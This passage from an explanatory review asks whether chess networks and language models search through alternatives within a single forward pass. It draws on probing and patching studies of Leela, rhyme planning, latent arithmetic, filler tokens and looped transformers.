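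Leela's training did not favour these safe moves in the forgotten puzzles. On these puzzles, the kind of tree search that produces Leela's training examples gave an average of 93% of its visits to the right move. Such positions are probably rare in training, so Leela may be applying a preference that works well in ordinary games to positions where it doesn't.

Leela has a second output, which estimates the result of the game. The researchers ran the network on the positions after the right move and after Leela's chosen move. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the right move more highly. Comparing the two positions would have corrected nearly all of the mistakes, but it takes an extra forward pass for each position. Leela did not make the comparison as well within the original pass.

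This is the clearest evidence that Leela doesn't reliably choose moves by comparing their outcomes. It comes from puzzles selected because Leela got them wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how often learned preferences override look-ahead in ordinary games.

### Look-ahead or a long pattern?

Critics of the look-ahead interpretation accept the measurements but explain them as pattern recognition. In the knight puzzle, Leela might have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is in the corner, its escape square is covered and a rook can reach the h-column. With more training, it could also learn exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a black bishop on d2 that can move back to h6 and block the rook.

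A network could apply such a pattern, which covers several moves, without working through them in order. The pattern would still depend on h4, because the rook has to be able to go there. Patching h4 would therefore disrupt it, and a probe could identify the rook's landing square. The two explanations differ mainly in their predictions for unfamiliar positions. A network that works through the moves could detect a block that was absent from its training, while a network that relies on the pattern would need to have learned that exception.

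In an analysis posted online, one critic tested Leela on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with exactly one winning first move. People invent these problems rather than taking them from games, so they are less like the positions Leela trained on. Leela found the winning move in slightly more than half of them.

Among the problems that ended in checkmate, Leela solved the longer ones more often than the shorter ones. When it found the right first move, it estimated White's chance of winning at about 40%, however long the solution was, compared with about 30% when it missed the move. A player who had worked out a forced checkmate would be nearly certain of winning, so the critic concluded that Leela mostly recognises promising attacks without calculating how they end.

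The effect of length is easier to explain away than the low estimates. Composers may give short problems more surprising first moves, which would make those problems harder regardless of the number of moves.

Erik Jenner, who led the original study, replied that the problems may be so hard that Leela often picks the right first move because it looks natural, without calculating why it works. His team had tried to exclude such cases by dropping puzzles that the weaker network could solve. He also thinks it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength. The critic accepts that the results are consistent with a mixture of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead. So they disagree more about what to call the mechanism than about how much Leela looks ahead.

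Jenner thinks patterns and look-ahead differ in degree. A network could learn the knight sacrifice for one exact set of squares, for that set and its mirror image, or for any position in which a pawn cannot safely leave its place in front of the king. Each rule covers more positions than the last and is more like a general method. Jenner places Leela somewhere in the middle because the same attention heads seem to handle future moves in many positions.

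The critic replies that matching even a broad pattern is not look-ahead, which means working through the moves to find out what happens. But a broad rule that reliably finds the consequences of unfamiliar moves would be hard to distinguish from look-ahead in practice. It is therefore more useful to ask how far the network generalises than where pattern matching ends and look-ahead begins.

The critic proposed training a network both to choose moves and to detect forced checkmates. Researchers would leave one type of checkmate out of the training data for the second task but keep it in the data for the first. If the network still detected forced checkmates of that type, it might be working through its own moves to the checkmate. Jenner expected it to succeed with a narrow type and was less sure about a broad one. Success would be ambiguous evidence of such a search, however, because the two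 tasks would share most of the network, and a pattern learned for one could help with the other.

A more informative test would leave a whole combination of events out of the training games. Researchers could remove every game in which a bishop can block a rook's checkmate along the h-column, keep games in which bishops block other checks, and then test the network on the knight sacrifice with a black bishop on d2. A network that relied on the pattern would still sacrifice the knight, because it had never learned this exception. A network that worked through the moves would find the block and not play the sacrifice.

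Leaving larger and larger groups of positions out of training, such as blocks on every column or by every piece, would then show how far the network's method extends. This would measure the degree that Jenner has in mind, but it would require retraining a strong chess network for each group.

### Does a longer line take more layers?

A grandmaster playing blitz can spend longer on a difficult position, but Leela's network can't do so in a single pass. Any extra search would therefore have to show up in its later layers or its mistakes.

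The evidence on whether longer lines are harder for Leela is mixed. Cruz's probes were generally less accurate for more distant moves, as expected if looking further ahead is harder. But Leela did better on longer composed checkmates, though the choice of problems may explain this. Leela's last layers also add the most to its play, especially in hard puzzles. In a tournament between layers using the logit lens, its rating rose from 1082 at layer 10 to 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 at the end. However, puzzle difficulty is measured by how often people fail to find the solution, not by how many lines they have to compare.

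In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied a related network called Maia-3, which imitates human players and has an adjustable skill setting. He removed each attention head in turn and measured how much the score of a move changed. He then averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by the total change from removing its heads. If the changes totaled 1 for layer 2 and 3 for layer 6, the average would be (2 × 1 + 6 × 3)/4, or layer 5.

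As Litman raised the skill setting from 700 to 2500, this average moved to deeper layers for every type of move he measured, including blunders. He then checked whether the shift was larger for longer checkmates. The solution shifted more than the best other move in the same position, by 0.15 layers for a checkmate in one, 0.10 for two and 0.12 for three. The differences between these figures are within the margin of error.

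This gives no sign that the network uses deeper layers for longer lines as skill rises. It is only indirect evidence about Leela, because Litman studied a different network and measured the change between skill settings, not how many layers each checkmate needs.

| Test | Result for Leela in one pass | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Several alternatives? | Yes, two lines in some positions | Small groups of selected puzzles |
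| An evaluation for each? | Partly, because scores depend on later moves | Long patterns could have the same effect |
| Does comparison affect the choice? | Partly, through the final softmax | Learned preferences can override look-ahead |
| What grows? | Probe errors tend to grow with distance | Mixed results for length, and number of lines not tested |

On this evidence, Leela looks ahead in some positions and may compare two lines, but it does not pass all four tests. To test for search more directly, researchers could create positions with two, three or four promising sacrifices, then block one of them several moves later. If Leela is searching, the blocked move's score before the softmax step should fall while the other sacrifices' scores stay about the same. If Leela can track only a limited number of separate lines, it should also miss more of these blocks as the number of sacrifices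 increases.

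## Do language models weigh several continuations before writing a word?

In its last step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary. It has one list of numbers for the current position, and each token has its own list of fixed weights. The model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products to get the token's score, and it does this for all tokens at once. If the lists are 8,192 numbers long, the scoring takes 14 gates in sequence by the earlier counting rules, one to multiply and 13 to add, whether the vocabulary has ten tokens or 131,072. Finding the highest of 131,072 scores by comparing them in pairs and keeping the higher score from each pair would take 17 more rounds.

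Every forward pass therefore ranks all possible next tokens in few serial steps. But as with Leela's list of moves, the ranking alone is not evidence of search. We could make a similar ranking by counting how often each word follows "starving" in a large collection of text, without working out how the sentence might end.

In one sense, the probability of a next word does depend on what could follow, because it equals the total probability of all the texts that begin with that word. Suppose a line of verse starts with "His hunger was" and can end in only three ways:

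- "a nasty habit", with a probability of 45%
- "like a starving rabbit", with a probability of 30%
- "like an old habit", with a probability of 25%

The next word is then "like" with 55% probability and "a" with 45%, even though the most probable line begins with "a". A network that had learned these percentages could output them without representing any of the three endings. The percentages measure how likely each word is, not how good the finished line would be. Further training can raise the scores of words that tend to lead to better answers, but a network could also learn that by recognition.

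To search over continuations, a model would have to represent some of them before choosing the next word. It would have to limit the search to a few candidates, since a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens allows about 17 billion two-token continuations. Researchers have looked for such candidates in rhyming poems, where the first line limits how the second can end.

### "Rabbit" and "habit"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers, who work at Anthropic, had expected it to write most of the line before looking for a rhyme at the last word.

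Researchers built a more readable copy of the network that breaks its activity into simple features, and traced which features led to "rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound of "it" had activated features for that rhyme, which activated the two words.

The copy is imperfect, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the result by changing activity in the original model. The "rabbit" features at the line break promoted words that introduce a comparison, such as "like". When the researchers suppressed these features, the model chose wording that led to "habit" instead. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, injecting "green"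 changed the model's next line from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

This is strong evidence of look-ahead, because a word the model had not yet written shaped the words before it. We know less about how common look-ahead is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their method may miss some plans. They say the method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

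The carrot poem meets the first criterion for search, since the model represented two possible endings. But Lindsey and colleagues report no test of whether it worked out a line for each ending and compared the results. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model used "habit" instead. This could happen if the model had compared the two endings, but also if they had competed in a parallel race, or if the rhyme had simply activated both words and the stronger one had guided the line.

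The experiment with "green" gives a reason to doubt that the model evaluates its candidates after proposing them. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so a model that checked each ending should have rejected it. Instead, the model wrote a sensible line ending in "green". The injection may have been too strong for any check to overcome, but the result fits a simpler process in which the rhyme activates suitable words and the model writes towards one of them.

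Researchers could test whether the model evaluates each possible ending separately by telling it not to use comparisons in the second line. This would rule out "like a starving rabbit" but not a line about a nasty habit. If the model evaluates each ending by the line that leads to it, the "rabbit" features should weaken at the line break while the "habit" features stay about the same.

### Do other models plan their rhymes?

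In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for planned rhymes in three families of open models (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3) with up to 70 billion weights. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to identify the word that would end the second line. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break was clearly more accurate than one at the first word of the second line. For Gemma, the gap grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

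To test whether the models used this information, the researchers replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In the largest Gemma model, with 27 billion weights, up to 63% of the lines then ended with the new rhyme. This figure comes from only five pairs of poems, and the rate varied from 40% to 90% between pairs. In every other model, including Qwen3 with 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, replacing the activity at the line break had almost no effect.

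These other models still rhymed. Patching the last word of the first line changed their rhymes, so they seem to have attended to that word while writing the second line. A probe could decode the rhyme at the line break because attention had copied information there, but the models did not rely on that copy. With probes alone, Ma and Rui would have concluded that several models used a plan stored at the line break, when only one did.

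In the large Gemma model, information about the rhyme moved from the last word of the first line to the line break at around layer 30 of 62. Five attention heads carried most of it. When Ma and Rui patched only the information that passed through these heads, 57% of the lines took the new rhyme.

Ma and Rui measured whether the new line had the right sound, so even this result does not show that Gemma had chosen a word by the end of the first line. At the line break, Gemma may have stored only a requirement such as "end in *-ight*", which a network can do without representing "night", "fight" and "light" as alternatives.

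Other studies also found that a model's internal activity can influence a word well before it is written. In *What's the plan?*, Maar and colleagues (2026) changed the coming rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many models by adding a chosen set of numbers to the models' internal activity. Ma and Rui report that, in this study too, most open models with up to 30 billion weights kept the rhyme information at the last word of the first line. Maar and colleagues also note that earlier programs wrote rhyming verse with relatively simple tools, so a good rhyme is weak evidence of planning.

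Hanna and Ameisen tested five sizes of Qwen-3 in the experiment described earlier, in which "accountant" leads a model to write "an". Only the models with at least 14 billion weights consistently chose the right article. Larger models therefore seem more likely to look ahead, but size can't be the only factor, since Llama 3.1 is more than twice as large as the Gemma model that planned at the line break.

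### Stored for later or already useful?

A model could hold information about a later word without having computed it for that purpose. In 2024, Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine distinguished two explanations for this information. In "pre-caching", the network computes features that don't help predict the next token but do help predict a later one. In "breadcrumbs", the features that help predict the next token also happen to help later.

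Suppose a model is reading a story about a rabbit. A feature for "this story is about a rabbit" helps predict both the next word and words ten tokens later. A probe that finds this feature might then predict some later words, even though the network computed the feature only to predict the next word.

Training can lead a transformer to pre-cache, or store information that is of no use until later. When the model predicts a word badly, training also adjusts the computation at earlier positions, because the prediction used information from them.

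Wu, Morris and Levine trained some networks so that each position learned only from its own next-token prediction. If ordinary networks benefit a lot from preparing for later words, these networks should perform much worse. On an artificial task designed to require preparation, the researchers found clear evidence of pre-caching. On ordinary text, their results fitted the breadcrumbs explanation better, although pre-caching increased with model size.

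A network could learn to guess a rhyme early because the guess helps it choose the first word of the line. In the poem about the moon, injecting "green" changed that first word from "Illuminating" to "Upon". The planned rhymes are therefore not a clear case of pre-caching, even though "rabbit" comes six words after "His".

Both explanations are compatible with a single stored word or rhyme, so neither requires the network to compare several ways to continue.

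### How far ahead can probes read?

Rhymes are a special case because one word constrains another from a distance. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes became less accurate the further ahead they predicted. Eight tokens ahead, they did no better than a guess based on how common each word is. In the couplets, the rhyme also came an average of about eight tokens after the line break, but the probes predicted it far more accurately.

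In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations contain information about where its written reasoning is going. They studied Qwen3-32B and a smaller model on 12 types of task. They had trained the smaller model on these tasks, which made its reasoning shorter and more predictable. They then trained probes to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer from the activations at each token of the reasoning.

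In one task, the models had to say whether a given digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a sequence, keeping a written count as they went through it. The whole sequence was in the prompt, so a model that could count ahead internally would have computed the answer before the written count ended. But after the second-to-last digit of the written count, the probe's probability for the right answer was still 51%, close to chance. After the last digit, it rose to 97% for the specially trained model and 94% for Qwen3.

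A graph task gave a similar result. The model had to decide whether two points lay on the same loop of links, and the probe could predict the answer only once the written reasoning had followed a complete path or loop. The models also scored close to chance on both tasks when they answered without written reasoning.

On general-knowledge questions, the probe could sometimes predict the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning, but these early predictions were usually less accurate than the answers the model gave directly. Xu and colleagues interpret them as a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a plan.

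The probes' accuracy also fell quickly when they predicted reasoning tokens further ahead. Xu and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the actual token was among the probe's five best guesses. For the specially trained model, accuracy was above 50% only for the next two tokens, except on tasks where the reasoning followed a regular pattern. The probes predicted the total length of the reasoning well on some tasks, but mainly because longer inputs needed more steps.

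A model could have a plan even if a probe predicts its later tokens poorly. A later token may not be settled yet, because it depends on sampling. If ten words were equally likely to come next, a probe with five guesses could be right only half the time, even if it could read everything in the network. A plan might also specify the content of a sentence without its exact words.

The probes are trained to predict the one continuation that the model went on to write, so they could be less accurate if the model represented several good continuations. Their short horizon is therefore better evidence against a fixed plan than against a set of alternatives. The counting task is more informative because it has only one correct answer, and the model did not seem to work that answer out even one digit in advance.

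### A small shared workspace

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a method that can reveal several candidate words at once. They measured how small changes in a network's activity affect the scores of all tokens, both immediately and later in the text, and averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts. They used these averages to turn the activity in any layer into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to write at some point, even if it never does.

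They compare the activity behind these words to a global workspace. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work in parallel, and a shared workspace makes a small amount of information available to all of them. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lists of words were meaningful from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Later layers and attention heads passed this activity on more strongly than other activity, and changing it often changed the model's answer.

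The method gave further evidence of look-ahead in poems. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the word "fight" was on the list before the model wrote a line ending in "coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the model's activity, the line ended in "morning light".

The workspace seems to have a limited capacity. At a typical position, it held about 25 active words, and it never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the network's activity. It probably held fewer ideas than words, because several words can represent one idea.

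Gurnee and colleagues tested this by giving the model lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, the workspace held only about six of the words read so far at any comma, and only one or two in any single layer. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list appeared in the workspace after the model had read only the first few. The researchers conclude that the model was representing the category "animals" rather than dozens of separate items. Finding many words in the workspace therefore does not necessarily mean that the model is weighing many continuations.

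The workspace can hold several possible answers at once. When the model silently counted a line's 40 characters, the workspace contained "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". These could be competing answers or a single rough estimate. In another test, the model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Ten possible answers tended to rank in the same order in the workspace as in the final scores, and the two rankings matched more closely in later layers. When the researchers replaced "soccer" with "rugby" in the workspace, the model answered "rugby".

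So several answers can be active to different degrees, and their strength can affect which one the model chooses. This nearly meets the first three tests, but naming a sport doesn't require working out what would follow from each answer. The strengths may only reflect how readily the model recalls each sport.

In other cases, one alternative dominates before the workspace makes much use of either. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences, such as one about a place someone had always wanted to visit, that contained a mixture of the numbers representing two countries. In early layers, the activity reflected the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it was close to the activity for one country or the other, even when the mixture was nearly even.

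Something similar happened when the model had to repeat or switch its previous choice between A and B, depending on whether the last result had made it "happy" or "sad". The prompt mentioned both strategies, but only the appropriate one was strongly present in the workspace. The model may have compared the two earlier or outside the workspace, or it may have followed a learned rule, such as "switch after a bad result", without comparing them.

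Working something out seems to need more of the workspace than holding a word there. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in a single pass, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, and 49 only in the last layers. A model could hold two concepts at the same position, but it had difficulty doing multi-step arithmetic while also holding an unrelated concept. If one calculation already competes with one extra word, a model may have difficulty working out several continuations side by side. Gurnee and colleagues did not test two calculations at once, so this remains an inference.

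Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the method also shows only which words are active, not how they relate to one another. If "rabbit", "habit" and "good" were all in the workspace, the method would not show which ending the model had rated as good.

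## How much can a language model work out without writing anything down?

Researchers can also study a forward pass without looking inside the model, by making it answer immediately and recording which problems it solves. They ask for only the answer, turn off any reasoning mode and limit how much the model can write. They also begin the model's reply with "Answer:" if the company's software allows it.

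The model can use more than one pass, because an eight-digit answer takes several tokens and each token takes its own pass. But it can't write down intermediate results and read them back.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. When the models answered directly, they got 14–40% right on school maths problems that take two to eight calculations, compared with 74–94% when they could write out their reasoning. On multiple-choice science questions, they got 82–95% right answering directly, and writing hardly helped, but they may have seen those questions in training. A more informative result is that, within a set of problems, direct answers became less accurate as the number of dependent steps rose. This does not by itself show that the models ran out of layers, because more steps also give a model more chances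 to make a mistake.

### Arithmetic scores from 2026

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 newer models on two kinds of arithmetic. The first was problems with five to seven nested operations, where the model had to work out the result inside a bracket before using it outside. The second was multiplying two four-digit numbers. The researchers repeated each test with filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem. In the results below, the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100, placed between the question and the answer.

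| Model | Nested arithmetic | With filler | Multiplication | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 22.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | 16.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

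GPT-5.5 solved nearly every nested problem, while GPT-5.2 solved fewer than a quarter. The researchers could not write the opening of the replies for these two models or for Opus 4.6, and they had no control over how each company ran its model. They therefore warn against ranking the models by these scores.

Qwen3.5 multiplied almost perfectly but solved fewer than a fifth of the nested problems, which most people would probably find easier. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand takes 16 single-digit products and a lot of carrying. A network can compute all 16 products at once, but it has to work through nested brackets from the inside out. Serial depth could explain part of this gap but not all of it, since Opus 4.6 did about equally well on both tasks, and the models may have had different amounts of practice at multiplication.

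### Chaining remembered facts

Some questions require a model to retrieve one fact before it can look up another. Suppose a model has learned separately that Ana's husband is Tom and that Tom was born in Oslo. To answer "Where was Ana's husband born?", it first has to retrieve the fact that her husband is Tom.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that four models, including GPT-4o, could perfectly recall each of the invented facts they were trained on. They could combine these facts when they reasoned in writing, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

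Models do better with real facts. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked models questions such as which letter comes last in the name of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 got 61% right and Kimi K2 got 69%. They also cite tests by Ryan Greenblatt in which Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 18% of questions that chained three facts, and 34% with 300 counting tokens before the answer. Real facts often appear together in training text, so a model may sometimes remember the combination instead of chaining its parts.

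The order of the layers can also stop a model from combining two facts. According to Brauer and colleagues, Eden Biran and others found that models identify the first answer (Tom, in the example) in early layers and look up the second fact in later ones. When Biran's team copied activity from a late layer back into an early one, the models correctly answered up to 66% of the questions they had got wrong. In those cases, the model had probably identified Tom too late, after the layers that could have supplied his birthplace. A network with dozens of layers can therefore run out of useful ones after only two look-ups.

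### Failing at two steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers between −99 and 99, then asked them to add up the numbers for a given set of words. The researchers measured the largest set each model could add with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reach that accuracy even with two words. DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning, managed about 200.

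Sinha and colleagues relate this failure to the difficulty transformers have with sequential tasks. But addition doesn't have to be sequential. A network could look up all the numbers at once and add them in pairs, so even 200 numbers would take only eight rounds of addition. A shortage of layers is therefore unlikely to explain a failure with two numbers.

The 80% threshold also matters. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, it can complete about

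ln *s* / ln *p*

steps with a success rate of *s*. For an 80% success rate, a model that is right 90% of the time at each step can complete about two steps, while one that is right 99% of the time can complete 22. Both could have the same number of layers.

All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models got the first step right every time, but that step needs only a look-up because the sum starts at zero. Adding the second number is the first real calculation, and Brauer and colleagues found a similar weakness there. They asked models for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon (74 + 6). DeepSeek V3 got 21% right and Kimi K2 got 27%. In a version with ten dots before the answer, they used the logit lens to see which numbers DeepSeek V3 was representing. When it answered wrongly, it usually still represented both atomic numbers but not their sum.

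DeepSeek V3 did better on a longer chain. In one problem, *ab* is 51, *da* is 2*ab* − 21, and the task is to find 3*da* − 79. This takes four dependent calculations, going from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. The model got 31% of these problems right without writing anything. That is consistent with its failure on the dictionary task, where the threshold was 80% accuracy.

### What meaningless tokens add

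Filler tokens let a network do more work in parallel, but they don't allow a longer chain of steps. Suppose an 80-layer network receives 100 dots between the question and the answer. Each dot has its own list of numbers, which passes through all 80 layers, so the network performs 8,000 extra layer updates. But information that reaches a dot in layer 30 can only move to another position in layer 31 or later, so no chain of steps can pass through more than 80 layers.

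This remains true if the model writes the dots itself, because the only information returned to the bottom layer is that the last token was a dot. Kimi K2.5's accuracy on chained equations still rose from 29% to 39% when it produced 25 dots before answering.

Fifty filler dots raised DeepSeek V3's score on sums of two facts only from 21% to 24%, but filler raised its score on chained equations from 31% to 61%. Since filler adds no layers, the extra problems the model solved cannot have needed more layers than it had. Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate results appeared in the same order across the layers with and without dots, but were spread over more positions with dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down.

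They also tested whether the model used what it stored at the dots. In the sums of two facts, the first number appeared mainly at early dots and the second at later ones. They took two questions that differed only in the first number and copied the activity at all the dots from one question to the other. On average, the answer to the question the activity came from rose from 88th to 18th place in the model's ranking of possible answers. Copying the activity at only the 12 positions where the first number was easiest to read produced 93% of this effect.

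A network can therefore keep separate results at separate positions and combine them at the end, as a parallel search would have to. Here, though, the results are two parts of one sum, so the model doesn't have to choose between them.

Baherwani and colleagues speculate that models could use filler to explore several candidate answers within a pass. They trained Qwen3-235B with rewards for correct answers, both with and without filler. Training made it more likely that at least one of eight sampled answers would be right, but it hardly improved the accuracy of a single answer. More varied guesses would have the same effect, and the researchers acknowledge having no direct evidence of several candidates inside the network.

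Filler can also help for reasons unrelated to the problem. When Qwen3-235B multiplied numbers without solved examples in the prompt, filler still helped after the researchers blocked it from receiving any information from the question, so the model can't have been using the filler tokens to work out the product. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions from tokens such as spaces, tabs and dashes, mostly in smaller models. These gains could come from extra computation or from a change in how the model responds to the prompt.

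The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 on nested arithmetic is especially doubtful. As the score rose from about 62% to about 92%, its margin of error grew from 2.4 to 3.1 points, when it should have shrunk if both scores came from the same number of answers. The higher score is probably based on fewer answers, which may have been easier to get right.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, offer different evidence that wrong direct answers don't always come from a lack of depth. They altered a model's activity once, at the last position of the prompt, before it started to reply. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy across 25 tasks from 46% to 85%. But they tailored the change to each question, using activity from both successful and unsuccessful written reasoning, so the change may have contained part of the solution.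 The model also wrote a short reply, about a tenth as long as its usual reasoning, which gave it some extra serial steps.

### Reading the question twice

Repeating the whole prompt helps more consistently than adding full stops, at least in older models. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) compared single and repeated prompts in 70 tests of seven models from early 2025. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 tests and did not significantly reduce it in any. Adding full stops to make the prompt as long as the repeated one did not help.

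Positions can't receive information from later ones, so if a prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th, the network processes the names without access to the question. If the prompt is repeated, the network can process every name in the second copy with the question already available. Repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21% to 97%. As with dots, the longest chain of steps still passes through the same number of layers.

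Repetition also helped more on multiple-choice questions when the answer options came before the question. On a first reading, the network can't assess how well an option answers a question it hasn't reached yet. The second copy lets it assess each option at that option's position. This would make it possible to compare the options, but a model could also improve by recognising the right option more easily, without comparing them.

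### Human minutes and serial steps

Researchers often describe a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. They can also calculate one for models that have to answer immediately. But the time people take is a poor guide to how many serial steps a network needs, and it doesn't show whether the network compared alternatives.

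A person might take three minutes to multiply two four-digit numbers. Most of that time goes on steps that a network can do in parallel, such as the 16 single-digit products, and the person also has to write down and check digits. A model that gives the right product immediately has done three minutes of human work, but the problem contains no alternatives to choose between. Other problems take people a long time because they have to remember a rare fact or find the right formula. A model that has stored the fact or formula may need only one look-up.

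A person can also add the numbers for two words in a few seconds, but DeepSeek-V3 often failed at this. So a model can have a long time horizon on one kind of problem and still fail at tasks of another kind that take people much less time.

### More alternatives, the same number of steps

To test whether a model searches through alternatives, researchers would need to change the number of alternatives without changing how many steps each one takes. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) describes a task they could adapt. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model has to say where the letters are after 2 to 24 swaps, either immediately or after writing out every step. The task varies the number of steps but not the number of letters.

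In the adapted version, the prompt would contain two, four or eight lists of three swaps each. The model would have to say immediately which list leaves A in the highest-numbered box. If A starts in box 1, the list "1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4" takes it to box 4, while "1 and 3, 2 and 3, 1 and 2" returns it to box 1. In some problems the best list should take A only as far as box 3, so that the model can't just look for a list that takes A to box 4. Researchers would also have to prevent shortcuts such as choosing a list whose last swap involves a high-numbered box.

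Following a list always takes three dependent steps. Comparing the results in pairs would add one round for two lists and three rounds for eight, so total depth would grow only slightly. As a control, researchers could use the same prompts but ask where one named list leaves A. If the model did well on the control but got worse at choosing as the number of lists grew, its difficulty would be in evaluating or comparing several lists, not in following one.

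The scores would need a correction for guessing. If a model finds the answer in a share *k* of problems and otherwise guesses among *n* lists, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. An accuracy of 60% means the model found the answer in 20% of problems with two lists, but in about 54% with eight.

Adding filler tokens would make the test more informative. If the model evaluates the lists in parallel and runs out of capacity, filler should help more with eight lists than with two. If researchers kept two lists and made each one longer, filler should stop helping once working through the swaps takes more layers than the network has.

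## What do recurrence, sampling and written reasoning change?

An 80-layer network runs 80 layers in each forward pass, however hard the question is. A brain can use the same circuits repeatedly on one problem, because neurons in the cortex send signals back to one another and to earlier stages of processing. At the earlier estimate of 100 neural steps a second, a person who thinks for five seconds has time for 500 steps.

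### Thirty milliseconds of recurrence

In 2019, Kohitij Kar and colleagues tested whether recurrence matters even when an animal recognises an object at a glance. They identified hundreds of "challenge" images on which monkeys and people did better than a feedforward network, which passes each image through its layers only once. They compared these with control images that monkeys and people found equally easy and the network had no trouble with.

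The team then recorded from the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. The object could be identified from the activity there about 30 milliseconds later for challenge images than for control images, enough time for about three extra neural steps. Feedforward networks predicted this late activity poorly. Networks with many more layers did better, and so did shallower networks with recurrence, which suggests that reusing a layer can replace adding one.

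A delay alone does not prove that recurrence causes the improvement, so in 2021 Kar and James DiCarlo used a drug to silence part of the prefrontal cortex while monkeys identified objects. Activity in the inferior temporal cortex became less informative from about 150 milliseconds after the image appeared, and the monkeys made more mistakes on the images that normally take longer to solve.

This is good evidence that the brain uses recurrence within a few hundred milliseconds. But the monkeys were recognising objects, so the experiments don't show that the brain uses the extra steps to compare alternatives.

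### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it outputs a token. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained one with 3.5 billion weights and eight layers. Two layers process the text first, four run in a loop, and two turn the result into probabilities for the next token. With 32 loops, the network has an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

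The loop starts from random numbers. On each pass, it receives its previous result and the processed text, so the question is always available to it. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of passes during training so that the network would also work with different numbers of passes later.

More loops improved the network's results on reasoning tests. The improvement levelled off after fewer loops on a set of simple science questions than on school maths problems, as we would expect if the maths problems need more steps. Geiping and colleagues hope that looping will let a network explore several directions at once, but these results don't show that it does, because a maths problem could also need more loops if its single line of reasoning is longer.

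At the earlier estimate of three layers per round, 132 layers allow 44 rounds of parallel search, just enough for the seven-move chess search described earlier, which takes 43. But looping does not make the network wider, so it still could not score that search's 22 billion end positions at once. More realistically, a looped network could use its extra depth to follow a few promising lines further or to work through positions in batches. The Sokoban agents described earlier made better plans when given extra runs through their layers.

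Each loop also makes the user wait for another pass through the repeated layers, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains. The usual way of storing results for later tokens needs separate memory for each loop, so 32 loops need 32 times as much memory for those layers as one loop.

Geiping and colleagues describe a design that saves memory by letting the loops share one store. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this would greatly increase serial depth. An early loop could read what a late loop computed at the previous token and continue from there, so the longest chain of steps would grow with every token.

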